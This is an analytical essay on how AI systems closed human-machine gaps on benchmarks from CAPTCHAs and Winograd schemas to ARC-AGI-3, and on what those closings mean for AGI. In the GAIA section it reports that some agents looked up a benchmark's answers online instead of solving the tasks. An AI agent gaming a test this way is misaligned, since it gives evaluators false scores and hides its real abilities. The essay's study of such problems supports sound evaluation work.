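A CAPTCHA is a test that keeps automated programs off a website, traditionally by having visitors type a distorted word. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, proposed building such tests from hard AI problems, meaning problems that researchers agree no existing program can solve. Under their definition, anyone with a program that passes the test can turn it into one that solves the underlying problem. They expected to benefit either way, since websites could tell people from programs until somebody broke the test, and breaking it would solve an open problem in AI.

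The CAPTCHAs that websites used were weaker than this. EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo used, showed one distorted English word from a list of 561. The program in Mori and Malik's *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003) identified the word 92% of the time by finding the best match on the list, which is much easier than reading any distorted text. On a harder version that required naming three of the overlapping words shown, it succeeded 33% of the time.

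Ten years later the gap closed in the way von Ahn and his colleagues had hoped. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery*, trained a neural network that completely transcribed over 96% of the house numbers in a set of photographs. The same kind of network, trained on the hardest category of Google's reCAPTCHA text, scored 99.8%. The advance was useful but narrow. Google used the house-number version to read close to 100 million addresses, but the network assumed that a house number had at most five digits, and each new kind of text required new training.

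Designers had meanwhile distorted the text further to stay ahead of the programs. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023), 1,400 people solved CAPTCHAs, and their accuracy on distorted text was between 50% and 84%. Programs now did better than people on this task, which had been chosen because people find it easy.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

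A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or phrase, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed a set of these as an alternative to the Turing test. They argued that grammar and word statistics wouldn't help, so a machine would need common sense about things like trophies and suitcases.

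In a 2015 study by David Bender, people answered 92% of the pronoun problems correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best program at the first contest, in 2016, scored 58% on a set of similar problems.

Some schemas did contain a shortcut. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. "Repaired" appears with "roof" more often than with "tree", so word statistics are enough to tell what "it" refers to. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2019) found 37 such schemas among 273. A Google system from 2018 scored 84% on those and 61% on the rest. The shortcut therefore helped, but too few schemas contained it to close the gap.

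Training on similar problems closed the gap on the Winograd schemas. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write about 44,000 new problems of the same kind for *WinoGrande*. After training on them, the language model RoBERTa scored 90% on the original schemas. It scored 79% on held-out WinoGrande problems, compared with 94% for people, but part of that difference arose because the designers had filtered out problems that were easy for RoBERTa.

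In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) then tested popular language models without such training, and gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. The models did no better than chance. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023), who include two of the challenge's designers, concluded that machines had beaten the test without acquiring the common sense it was meant to measure.

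That conclusion fits the systems of 2019 better than later ones. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 scored 88% with no training aimed at schemas. They flagged 45% of the schemas as possibly present in its training text, but it scored only 2.6 points lower on the rest. Within a year, broad improvement had brought a general model to nearly the same score as the 2019 systems. But they also noted that GPT-3 had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, which is the kind of knowledge the schemas were supposed to require.

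### SWAG, HellaSwag and adversarial selection

SWAG was an attempt to remove shortcuts in advance. Each question gives a description of a moment in a video and four possible continuations, of which one really came next. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, produced the wrong continuations by adversarial selection, which worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote a large number of wrong endings for each question.
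2. The designers split the questions at random into two parts and trained simple classifiers on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, they replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers spotted easily with ones the classifiers found harder.
4. They repeated the split, the training and the replacement until the classifiers did little better than guessing.
5. Crowdworkers checked the result and removed questions where a wrong ending was as plausible as the real one.

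People scored 88% and the best system 59%. Two months later, Google's BERT scored 86%.

The follow-up paper, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), examined how BERT had closed the gap. Given only the four endings, without the description, BERT still picked the right one about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered its accuracy by less than ten points. BERT had learned to recognize text written by the weaker language model, which required little understanding of the scene. The filtering had removed the patterns that the 2018 classifiers could find, but it left others that BERT could find.

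HellaSwag repeated the procedure, using a better language model to generate text and BERT itself to filter it. BERT's accuracy fell to 47%, while people scored 96%. By July 2019, RoBERTa had reached 85%.

RoBERTa is largely BERT with longer training on more data, so a gain of 38 points on HellaSwag in two months needs explaining. The gains were much smaller on two tests that nobody had filtered against BERT. Scores rose from 87% to 90% on the inference test MNLI, and from 72% to 83% on RACE, a set of English exam questions. High scores have less room to rise, but the comparison looks similar when measured by the share of BERT's errors that RoBERTa removed, which was 72% on HellaSwag, 40% on RACE and 27% on MNLI.

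Choosing questions that one model fails can make an equally good model look better. Suppose two models each solve 800 of 1,000 candidate questions, and a designer keeps the 200 that model A fails. Model A now scores 0%. If A solved half of the questions that model B fails, B fails only 100 of the 200 and scores 50%. A chart would show a 50-point jump, but it would reflect only how far the two models' mistakes overlap.

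HellaSwag's remaining gap closed more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023, up from 85.5% for GPT-3.5. The gain looks broad, since the same two models went from 70% to 86% on MMLU's exam questions, but HellaSwag could still be answered partly through shortcuts. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the questions were removed, the tested models kept more than 65% of their choices. Some of those choices were wrong, so the figure isn't an accuracy score, but a model that relied mainly on the scene would have changed its answers more often.

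### SuperGLUE's human baseline

SuperGLUE combined eight language tasks, including one built from Winograd schemas, to test general language understanding. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported average scores of 89.8 for humans and 71.5 for the best BERT-based system. In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3, above the human average.

For four tasks in the human baseline, Wang and colleagues reused scores from earlier papers. For the other four, they paid crowdworkers to answer a sample of the questions after a short training phase. People scored 100% on two of the tasks, but on MultiRC, a reading task, they got every part of a question right only 52% of the time.

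Averaging therefore combined easy tasks with tasks on which people did badly or disagreed with the answer key. Google's T5 came within a point of the human average in October 2019 because it beat people by 11 points on that MultiRC measure, even though it trailed them by 5 to 6 points on the two tasks people found trivial. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), who built T5, suspected that the scoring favoured machines on the reading tasks. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found further problems, including wrong answers in the key and humans who had answered far fewer questions than the systems.

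Developers closed the SuperGLUE gap by training a model separately on each task's own examples. DeBERTa, which was trained this way, could not carry out a new task described in plain English. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its prompt, averaged 72 and scored 49% on a task about word meanings where guessing earns 50%. When the gap closed, neither model fully had the general language understanding that SuperGLUE is named for.

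### GAIA

GAIA's designers expected that doing well on the test would require an assistant as robust as the average person. In 2023, GPT-4 trailed people by 77 points overall. The Decoder reported that even on the simplest questions, GPT-4 using plugins chosen by people succeeded only about 30% of the time.

In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research, an agent trained to browse the web and write reports, scored 67% overall and 48% on the hardest questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later reached 74.5% on the leaderboard described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 17 points below the human baseline.

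Most of this progress appears to be broad. The companies were training agents to search, handle files and use tools because customers wanted those skills, and scores on desktop tasks and programming rose over the same period. But the answers to GAIA's 165 public questions are also public, so an agent with web access can cheat by looking them up. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some agents searched online for a benchmark's data instead of solving the task, so evaluators need to check what an agent did before relying on its score on those questions.

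Scores also rose before systems had the robustness that the scores were meant to indicate. When OpenAI released deep research, it warned that the agent sometimes made up facts and had difficulty telling authoritative information from rumour.

### How the original ARC closed

The original ARC was supposed to require fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new kinds of problems. The winner of the first competition in 2020 reached about 20% by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this remained the dominant approach for three years.

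Two methods raised scores in 2024. Competition entrants used test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains its neural network on each puzzle's examples before answering. The best prizewinning entry scored 53.5%. OpenAI's o3 instead produced long chains of reasoning.

In the post announcing o3's results, ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could reach 81% on the private puzzles, between o3's scores of 75.7% and 87.5%. The puzzle sets differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but specialized programs were evidently doing about as well as the reasoning model.

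Some of those specialized programs are tiny. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles with no training data except the puzzle itself. GPT-3, which scored zero, has 175 billion parameters. Neither small model can do anything except fill in grids. Their scores fall well short of closing the gap, but they show that a system can solve a good share of the puzzles without being general.

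The evidence of a broad gain is better for o3, because OpenAI announced much higher scores on hard mathematics and programming at the same time. OpenAI had also trained it on public ARC puzzles, which may have raised its ARC score. When ARC Prize tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored 53%. That version also used less computation, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from the training data.

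The date the gap closed depends on which human baseline is used. The average person scored 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles, and o3 beat that score in December 2024. The two people who tried the private set scored 97% to 98%. AI reached that level in February 2026, when ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

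### The drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and changed the puzzles, which makes it a test of how well the earlier success carried over. ARC Prize (2025) published these scores at the launch:

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% |
| o3 preview (low computation) | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| Best prizewinning entry of 2024 | 53.5% | 3% |
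| o3-mini (high effort) | 35% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% |

People's average score hardly changed, while every AI system's score fell to nearly zero. If o3 had acquired the ability that people use, its score should have fallen by a few points rather than seventy.

Adversarial selection exaggerates the difference, though. The designers removed puzzles that the 2020 programs had solved, studied where reasoning models went wrong, and wrote new puzzles to exploit those weaknesses. The new puzzles also took people longer, but people could take the extra time. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an average of about 300 seconds per task, against 30 for the original, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 2.3 minutes, still more than four times the original. Part of o3's drop on the new puzzles therefore reflects longer chains of steps, and part reflects how the designers chose the puzzles.

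Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three from one version of the benchmark to the next, whatever the method. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining known rules. Their figures included an exception, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93.0% on one version and 68.8% on the next. Five months later, Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4%. Because the drop shrank so quickly, the limit is more likely a matter of degree than a fundamental one.

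### How ARC-AGI-2 closed

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3 preview (estimate) | about 4% | $200 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | about $31 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |

At the start, ARC Prize said on its *ARC-AGI-2* page that log-linear scaling, where each fixed gain in score requires multiplying computation by a constant factor, could not beat the benchmark. It said that beating the benchmark would require new methods of adapting during the test or entirely new systems.

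At the end of 2025, ARC Prize singled out a method called the refinement loop, in which a program repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it against the puzzle's examples, and uses the errors to improve it. This works well on ARC because the solver can immediately check whether a rule fits the examples, which is not possible for most everyday problems.

Training aimed at the test also contributed, at least in the competition. Vahdati and colleagues point out that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. The evidence for the commercial models is indirect. ARC Prize suspects they were trained on many similar puzzles but says it can't tell how much this helped.

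The offline winners of 2026 are easier to examine because they had to publish their methods. Frieder built his entry on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a freely available model. Several agents wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them in separate workspaces, and another agent then checked and revised the answers. He found no single component that explained the result. One of his selected entries used weights trained by reinforcement learning, so the system relied on both general coding skill and preparation for ARC. At the other extreme, Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which would have won the competition a year earlier.

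### Did ARC predict the breakthroughs?

When it launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize wrote that its earlier benchmarks had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents." The record supports one of these claims, prediction and tracking, better than the other.

Reasoning models arrived before the jump on ARC. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. ARC Prize tested it within days and found that it scored 21% on the public evaluation puzzles, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. But the improvement was already clear on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, where OpenAI reported 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1. The jump on ARC came three months later, with o3. DeepSeek's R1, which matched o1 on contest mathematics in January 2025, scored only 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1. So it is hard to accept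 ARC Prize's statement in March 2025 that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint the moment of the change. It did detect something that R1 lacked and o3 had, perhaps the ability to use a lot of computation effectively on an unfamiliar puzzle.

Chollet deserves credit for one prediction. He had long maintained that training ever larger language models on more text would not solve ARC, and it didn't. GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of that kind, scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 in early 2025. He had also said he thought a search over programs guided by a neural network would work. He gave no date for either prediction. After o3's result, he described the model as a version of this idea, with two differences he called significant: its "programs" were English sentences that it could not run and check, and it depended on human-written examples of reasoning. He was inferring how o3 worked, since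 OpenAI had not published the details.

The case for coding agents is much weaker. The launch post for ARC-AGI-2 listed three weaknesses of AI: giving meaning to symbols, applying several rules together, and changing a rule according to context. It said a winner would need to be adaptable and efficient but did not mention coding agents, although Anthropic had released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, a month earlier. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize's review of the year named refinement loops as the central theme, as did Chollet and colleagues in January 2026. The link to coding agents appears in March 2026 as a retrospective description, when the best score was already 84.6%.

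*ARC-AGI-3* makes the more careful claim that rising ARC-AGI-2 scores confirmed an improvement in reasoning, which made coding tools good enough to sell. The timing is roughly right, since ARC-AGI-2 scores and the use of coding agents both rose sharply in late 2025. But progress in coding was visible earlier on SWE-Bench Verified, which measures programming directly. The best score there had already reached 72% by April 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 scores were still below 5%. AI also has several notable advances each year, so a benchmark gap that closes at any time will coincide with one of them.

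ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of foresight, because ARC Prize listed the abilities it required before any model did well on it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can look for a shortcut by removing information that a solver should need, as Zellers and his colleagues did when they deleted the scene from SWAG. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, and it works best on multiple-choice questions. It reveals little on ARC, because a solver that never sees the examples can't work out the rule and has no list of answers to choose from.

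If training aimed at the test raised a model's score, the score should drop on newly written tasks that people find no harder. This comparison isolates the effect of that training only if the designers write the new tasks the same way as the old ones and don't select them to be hard for current AI. Neither ARC-AGI-2 nor WinoGrande meets this condition. Comparing a model before and after it trains on similar material is more direct, but for commercial models only the developer can do this.

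Evidence of a broad gain has to come from other tests over the same months, preferably ones the developer had no reason to prepare for. Mathematics and programming tests are imperfect for this because every leading company trains its models for both.

By these standards, the cases sort roughly as follows. The starting gap is the difference between the human score and the best AI score at or near the test's launch.

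| Test | Starting gap | When AI caught up | Main explanation | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted-text CAPTCHAs | no common measure | 2003 (EZ-Gimpy), 2013 (reCAPTCHA) | shortcut at first, then a broad gain in reading | short word list; same method read house numbers |
| Winograd schemas | 34 points (2016) | 2019 | training aimed at the test | chance-level results without it |
| SWAG | 29 points | October 2018 | shortcut | 75% correct without the scene |
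| HellaSwag | 48 points | March 2023 | selection effect, then broad gains | larger jump than on unfiltered tests; MMLU rose too |
| SuperGLUE | 18 points | January 2021 | training aimed at the test | GPT-3 scored far lower with only a few examples |
| GAIA | 77 points | 17 points left at 74.5% | mostly broad gains | other agent tests rose too |
| ARC-AGI-1 | over 90 points for language models | December 2024 (average person) | broad gain, with some training on public puzzles | jumps in mathematics and programming |
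| ARC-AGI-2 | 56 points (average person) | by February 2026 (average person) | broad gains and training aimed at the test, in unknown shares | higher scores on other tests; signs of ARC data in training |

On Winograd schemas, a specially trained model was the first to close the gap, and a general model came close a year later. On ARC-AGI-2, general commercial models came first, passing 80% by February 2026, and the offline competition entries, which were built for ARC and ran on modest hardware, followed in December. When a specialized system closes a gap, forecasters therefore can't assume that general models are still far behind or that they have already closed it.

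## Whether a closed gap is progress toward AGI

GPT-6 Astra closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, on hidden games and with one of two harnesses. People who accept that result still disagree about what it means. ARC Prize considers it progress toward AGI but not AGI itself. Some critics doubt that any single test can measure general ability, and others object that designers exaggerate both a gap and its closing when they pick tasks that AI fails. Still others think the gap never mattered much, because AI was already solving research problems in mathematics while it failed at simple games.

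### Failure rules AGI out, but success doesn't prove it

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human. In April 2026, it released records of people playing ARC-AGI-3 and described them as evidence that AGI doesn't exist yet. Under this definition, a system that can't learn a simple game isn't AGI, but even if it could learn the game, it might still be unable to learn something else.

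In a January 2025 post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Chollet had applied the same reasoning to the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, which he called the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence. He argued that a system that failed it had almost no ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but that passing showed only some fluid intelligence, not how close the system was to a human.

A little probability makes the asymmetry exact. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that a system is AGI, and let *f* be the chance that a system short of AGI would pass. If every AGI would pass, then

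$$P(\text{AGI}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

and the chance after a failure is zero. With *p* at 2% and *f* at 20%, a pass raises the chance of AGI to about 9%. With *f* at 80%, it rises only to 2.5%. AI systems have now passed all three ARC benchmarks with at least one harness, and ARC Prize regards none of those systems as AGI, so *f* can't be small.

Passing a benchmark can be evidence that AGI is closer even if it is only weak evidence that AGI has arrived. Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress toward AGI, Semafor reported. In a Fast Company Middle East interview, *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that solving the games properly takes "the ingredients of human intelligence but on a very small scale". A player learns for five or ten minutes rather than the decades a person spends learning,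 and the games' rules are far simpler than the world's. Even a near-perfect score would therefore be progress, but it would not amount to human-level intelligence.

ARC Prize reached almost the same verdict on Astra in September. It called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Before the result, it had said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

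Some press coverage had made stronger claims. Semafor wrote that the test would warn when true AGI arrives. QOSHE's *This new benchmark could expose AI’s biggest weakness* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company feature, suggested that a high score could be evidence of AGI, since an AI that did most paid work would have to reason through unfamiliar situations. That is a reason to think AGI needs this ability, but not that the ability is enough for AGI.

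In the spring, Chollet had also made it a condition that the model solve the games without brute force and without training on millions of similar ones. Astra's play is good evidence that it did not use brute force. It usually needed fewer moves than the median person, and it kept notes in its own shorthand, such as a three-step plan to extend one part of a mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. The notes don't show whether Astra had trained on similar games, because a model that had practised on many invented games might take equally good notes. ARC Prize's post does not discuss Astra's training.

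His explanation of why models failed has held up less well. In March he said that they depended on memorization and retrieval, had very little ability to recombine what they knew, and that this was how "the entire paradigm works". Six months later Astra saturated the test. Either OpenAI had improved its models' ability to recombine knowledge, or they already had more of that ability than he thought. The second must be partly true, because OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings, without changing the model.

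That experiment also weakens the supposedly safer claim that failing the test rules out AGI. A failure rules out AGI only if the test conditions would let an AGI succeed and people do succeed. The average human tester scored about 48% on the public games, and nobody concludes that the testers lacked general intelligence. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, on games that are probably harder. So by the end of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 no longer shows the failure that ARC Prize pointed to in April, unless AGI has to match the official baseline under every harness. ARC Prize may well be right that current models aren't AGI, but its case now depends on abilities that the games don't test.

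### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that tests of "general" ability can't have construct validity. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but finds that the door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside. They argued that a benchmark can't contain everything either, because any dataset is finite and is made at a particular time and place, for a particular purpose.

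Raji and her colleagues traced the problem to a change in what benchmarks were for. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to hold contests in which everyone received the same training data and a referee scored the entries. Validity was manageable to assess because it depended on whether the data resembled the job the machine was supposed to do. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and SuperGLUE kept the contest format but were meant to test general vision or general language understanding instead of a specific job. Designers then filled these benchmarks with whatever tasks were easy to obtain. Raji and her colleagues also cited Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many machine-learning researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

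Only part of this criticism applies to ARC. Chollet based its tasks on a theory of what people know in early childhood, rather than choosing them for convenience. But ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games that one organization commissioned, all on the same kind of grid. Raji and colleagues deliberately left AGI aside and wrote about narrower claims such as language understanding, but if a dataset can't establish those, it can hardly establish AGI.

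Contest scores can also rise without any improvement in reasoning. Frieder had to fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto limited hardware, so he removed parts of it, stored much of the rest at three-bit precision and trained a small helper model to speed up its output. This engineering makes a better agent possible under contest rules, but it doesn't make the underlying model any better at working out a new game.

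The usual defence of benchmarks is more modest than the claims Raji and her colleagues attacked. In the Epoch AI podcast on benchmarks, Greg Burnham said that, barring outright cheating, a high score shows a system can do tasks like those in the test. The score alone doesn't show how much further the ability extends, which has to be investigated separately. He thinks recent models generalize somewhat beyond what benchmarks cover, since coding agents are useful for work that doesn't look like any public test, although companies may have trained them on many more tasks than outsiders know about.

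His colleague Tom Adamczewski replied that nobody can say which tasks count as "tasks like those". How well an AI plays a new video game may reveal little about how it would do as an office temp. His example was GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, which is nearly saturated, although he sees no matching jump in productivity statistics. Burnham answered that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, with every document supplied, so a high score never implied that AI could automate whole jobs. Both are describing a failure of construct validity, caused partly by the test's name.

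### Do models use the intended concepts?

For ARC-style puzzles, researchers can check construct validity more directly by asking solvers how they got their answers. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They compared o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with people from an earlier study. Each solver had to draw the output grid and state the rule in words.

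The team then rated each rule by hand as matching the designers' concept, fitting the examples in some unintended way, or wrong. One member rated each rule and another reviewed it. In a separate check on 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time. The stated rule was consistent with the grid the model drew in over 90% of the cases the team examined, so it was a reasonable guide to how the model had solved the puzzle.

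In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear, which is how a human participant described the rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by each colour's number, and delete the first two. This fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and Gemini's output was wrong. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude listed the least frequent colour numbers and picked the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

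The figures below are for puzzles given as text, with medium reasoning effort and the option to run Python code. People saw pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3 produced correct grids slightly more often than people did, but it solved at most 55% of the puzzles using the intended rule. The human figure is less certain because the raters could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. If the unclear rules were intended as often as the clear ones, people solved about 67% of the puzzles using the intended rule, 12 points above o3's maximum. If none of the unclear rules were intended, the human figure drops to 54% and the difference disappears.

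Accuracy can also understate a model's ability, as it did when the models worked from images. With Python, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right, but 40.0% of its rules matched the intended concept. It often understood the puzzle and then drew the grid incorrectly.

The main finding is open to reasonable objections. People never saw the colour numbers, so they could not have exploited them, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested what people would do with the text version. They also say that an unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one. For AGI, the rule needs to work on new inputs, whether or not it was intended.

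*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this by generating 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test inputs, on the same 16 concepts. The best model got 63% of the individual grids right but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63% chance on every input would solve all ten on only about 1% of puzzles. So models do find rules that hold across many cases, but on many other puzzles their rule sometimes fails or they misapply it.

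The same group examined the models' internal activity and found that puzzles clustered by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, much more than by concepts like "inside and outside". This suggests that models form stable abstractions, though often not the ones the designers had in mind. All of these were open models, well behind the best commercial ones, and the three that Beger's team rated date from 2025, so neither study can settle how Astra plays.

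ARC-AGI-3 probably leaves less room for accidental success, because later levels build on earlier ones and a false rule that happened to work once is likely to fail soon afterwards. A player who finishes every level of nearly every game in fewer moves than the median person must have a fairly accurate idea of how the games work. Results from the games alone can't show whether that ability extends beyond small grid games.

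### Choosing tasks because AI fails them

Adversarial selection creates a statistical problem even if the test measures the right thing. AI systems don't give the same answer every time, so a model may fail a task it usually solves. When designers select the tasks a model failed, they include some that it failed by chance. The model solves some of these on the next attempt and its score rises, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

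A hypothetical benchmark starts with 1,000 tasks that people solve 90% of the time. An AI has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, a 50% chance for each of another 300, and a 10% chance for each of the remaining 200, so it solves 620 on average. The designers run it once and keep the tasks it fails, which on average are 50 from the first group, 150 from the second and 180 from the third, or 380 in all. They then run the same AI again on those tasks, and a year later they run a better AI whose chances are 95%, 75% and 40% for the three groups.

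| | All 1,000 tasks | The 380 kept |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 90% |
| AI, first run | 62% | 0% |
| Same AI, second run | 62% | 36% |
| Better AI | 78% | 61% |

The benchmark showed a starting gap of 90 points when the true gap was 28, and an improvement of 61 points when the true improvement was 16. Of those 61 points, 36 came from retesting an AI that hadn't changed. A designer can remove those 36 points by running the AI a second time before publication and reporting the second score. The remaining 25 points still exaggerate the improvement, because the tasks kept in the benchmark are mostly ones where this AI had room to improve.

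Luck played little part in ARC-AGI-3, however. If it had, scores would have risen in the next run or with the next similar model, but official scores stayed at 1.5% or below until July. The more relevant selection there was the choice of a whole type of task that AI was bad at, and running the model again doesn't correct for that. Selection can also favour people. A hard game was more likely to meet ARC Prize's two-person minimum if its testers happened to do well, so a second group would probably finish it less often.

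Burnham similarly criticized many older benchmarks for collecting tasks that AI happened to be unable to do. He learned nothing from success on them beyond that niche. He mentioned counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", a well-known difficulty for language models. By this standard, a closed gap is informative only if the task mattered before AI failed at it.

ARC Prize can answer that it never set out to estimate average ability. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the residual gap "definitionally a moving target", and designers find it by looking for failures. This answer supports the argument that failure rules out AGI, since a single easy task that AI reliably fails is a counterexample however the designers found it. But it doesn't justify treating the size of the gap as the distance to AGI, or the speed at which it closes as the rate of progress. A fall from 99 points to zero in six months doesn't mean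 that AI covered the whole distance to AGI, or any particular share of it.

### Hard mathematics and easy games

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that if cutting any single link in a network leaves everything that was connected still connected, one can choose closed loops so that every link belongs to exactly two of them. At the time, the same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games.

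Commentators drew opposite lessons from this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% scandalous for a model that could refute a famous conjecture and was excellent at programming. One can also conclude that a poor score on a children's puzzle does little to limit what a system can achieve if it can prove theorems that people could not. Adamczewski takes a similar position. He doesn't find the term AGI very useful, because AI's abilities are so uneven that it could have a huge effect on the economy before it could do everything people do. He would rather ask which abilities matter and test those.

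OpenAI attributed part of the contrast to the harness, but Sol stayed below the average tester even with OpenAI's settings. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness. It evidently had much of the necessary ability in July, but people had to supply the method and use a higher reasoning setting to rerun the games it had done badly on.

OpenAI also mentioned that Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, and that the business professor Ethan Mollick had shown it winning a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ends. Both games are much longer than ARC's. But players have written walkthroughs of FireRed for over twenty years, and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel to a popular game, so neither is as unfamiliar as ARC-AGI-3's games.

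Some of the contrast remained even with a better harness, perhaps because the tasks differ in how clearly they define success. A conjecture comes with a precise statement of what would count as success, while a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to find out what the goal is. A system could be very good at the first kind of problem and poor at the second, and its low score would then be a useful warning about jobs in which nobody specifies the goal.

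According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team said in December that recent mathematical proofs and ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same abilities: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. Sol's results fit this claim poorly, unless the harness caused nearly all of its failure on ARC-AGI-3. The model had just settled a fifty-year-old conjecture, yet it got no further than the first level of most games.

### What would separate these views

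The most useful experiment would test ordinary people, a new model and its predecessor on new easy tasks, written after the new model's release by people who don't check what AI fails at. The people and both models would have comparable memory and tools. Without the predecessor's score, a high score for the new model could mean either that AI has improved or that the tasks were never hard for AI.

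| Result on the new tasks | What it would support |
|---|---|
| New model close to people, predecessor far behind | The closed gap reflected a broad gain |
| Both models far behind people | The new model had beaten only the old test |
| Both models close to people | Selection had exaggerated the original gap |

The 1,600 puzzles from Mondorf and colleagues come close to this, because a program generated them from combinations of scenes and actions without looking for failures. Testing Astra, Sol and a group of people on them would be an inexpensive start, although it wouldn't measure performance on tasks outside those combinations.

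Burnham mentioned having AI play whatever new game is popular on the sales platform Steam. He also suggested keeping two unrelated tests hidden, such as one of video games and one of dull office work, and watching whether scores rise on both at the same time. He thought this would be good evidence of a general ability. But he acknowledged that a company might happen to have bought training tasks that resemble one of the hidden tests, and outsiders would not know.

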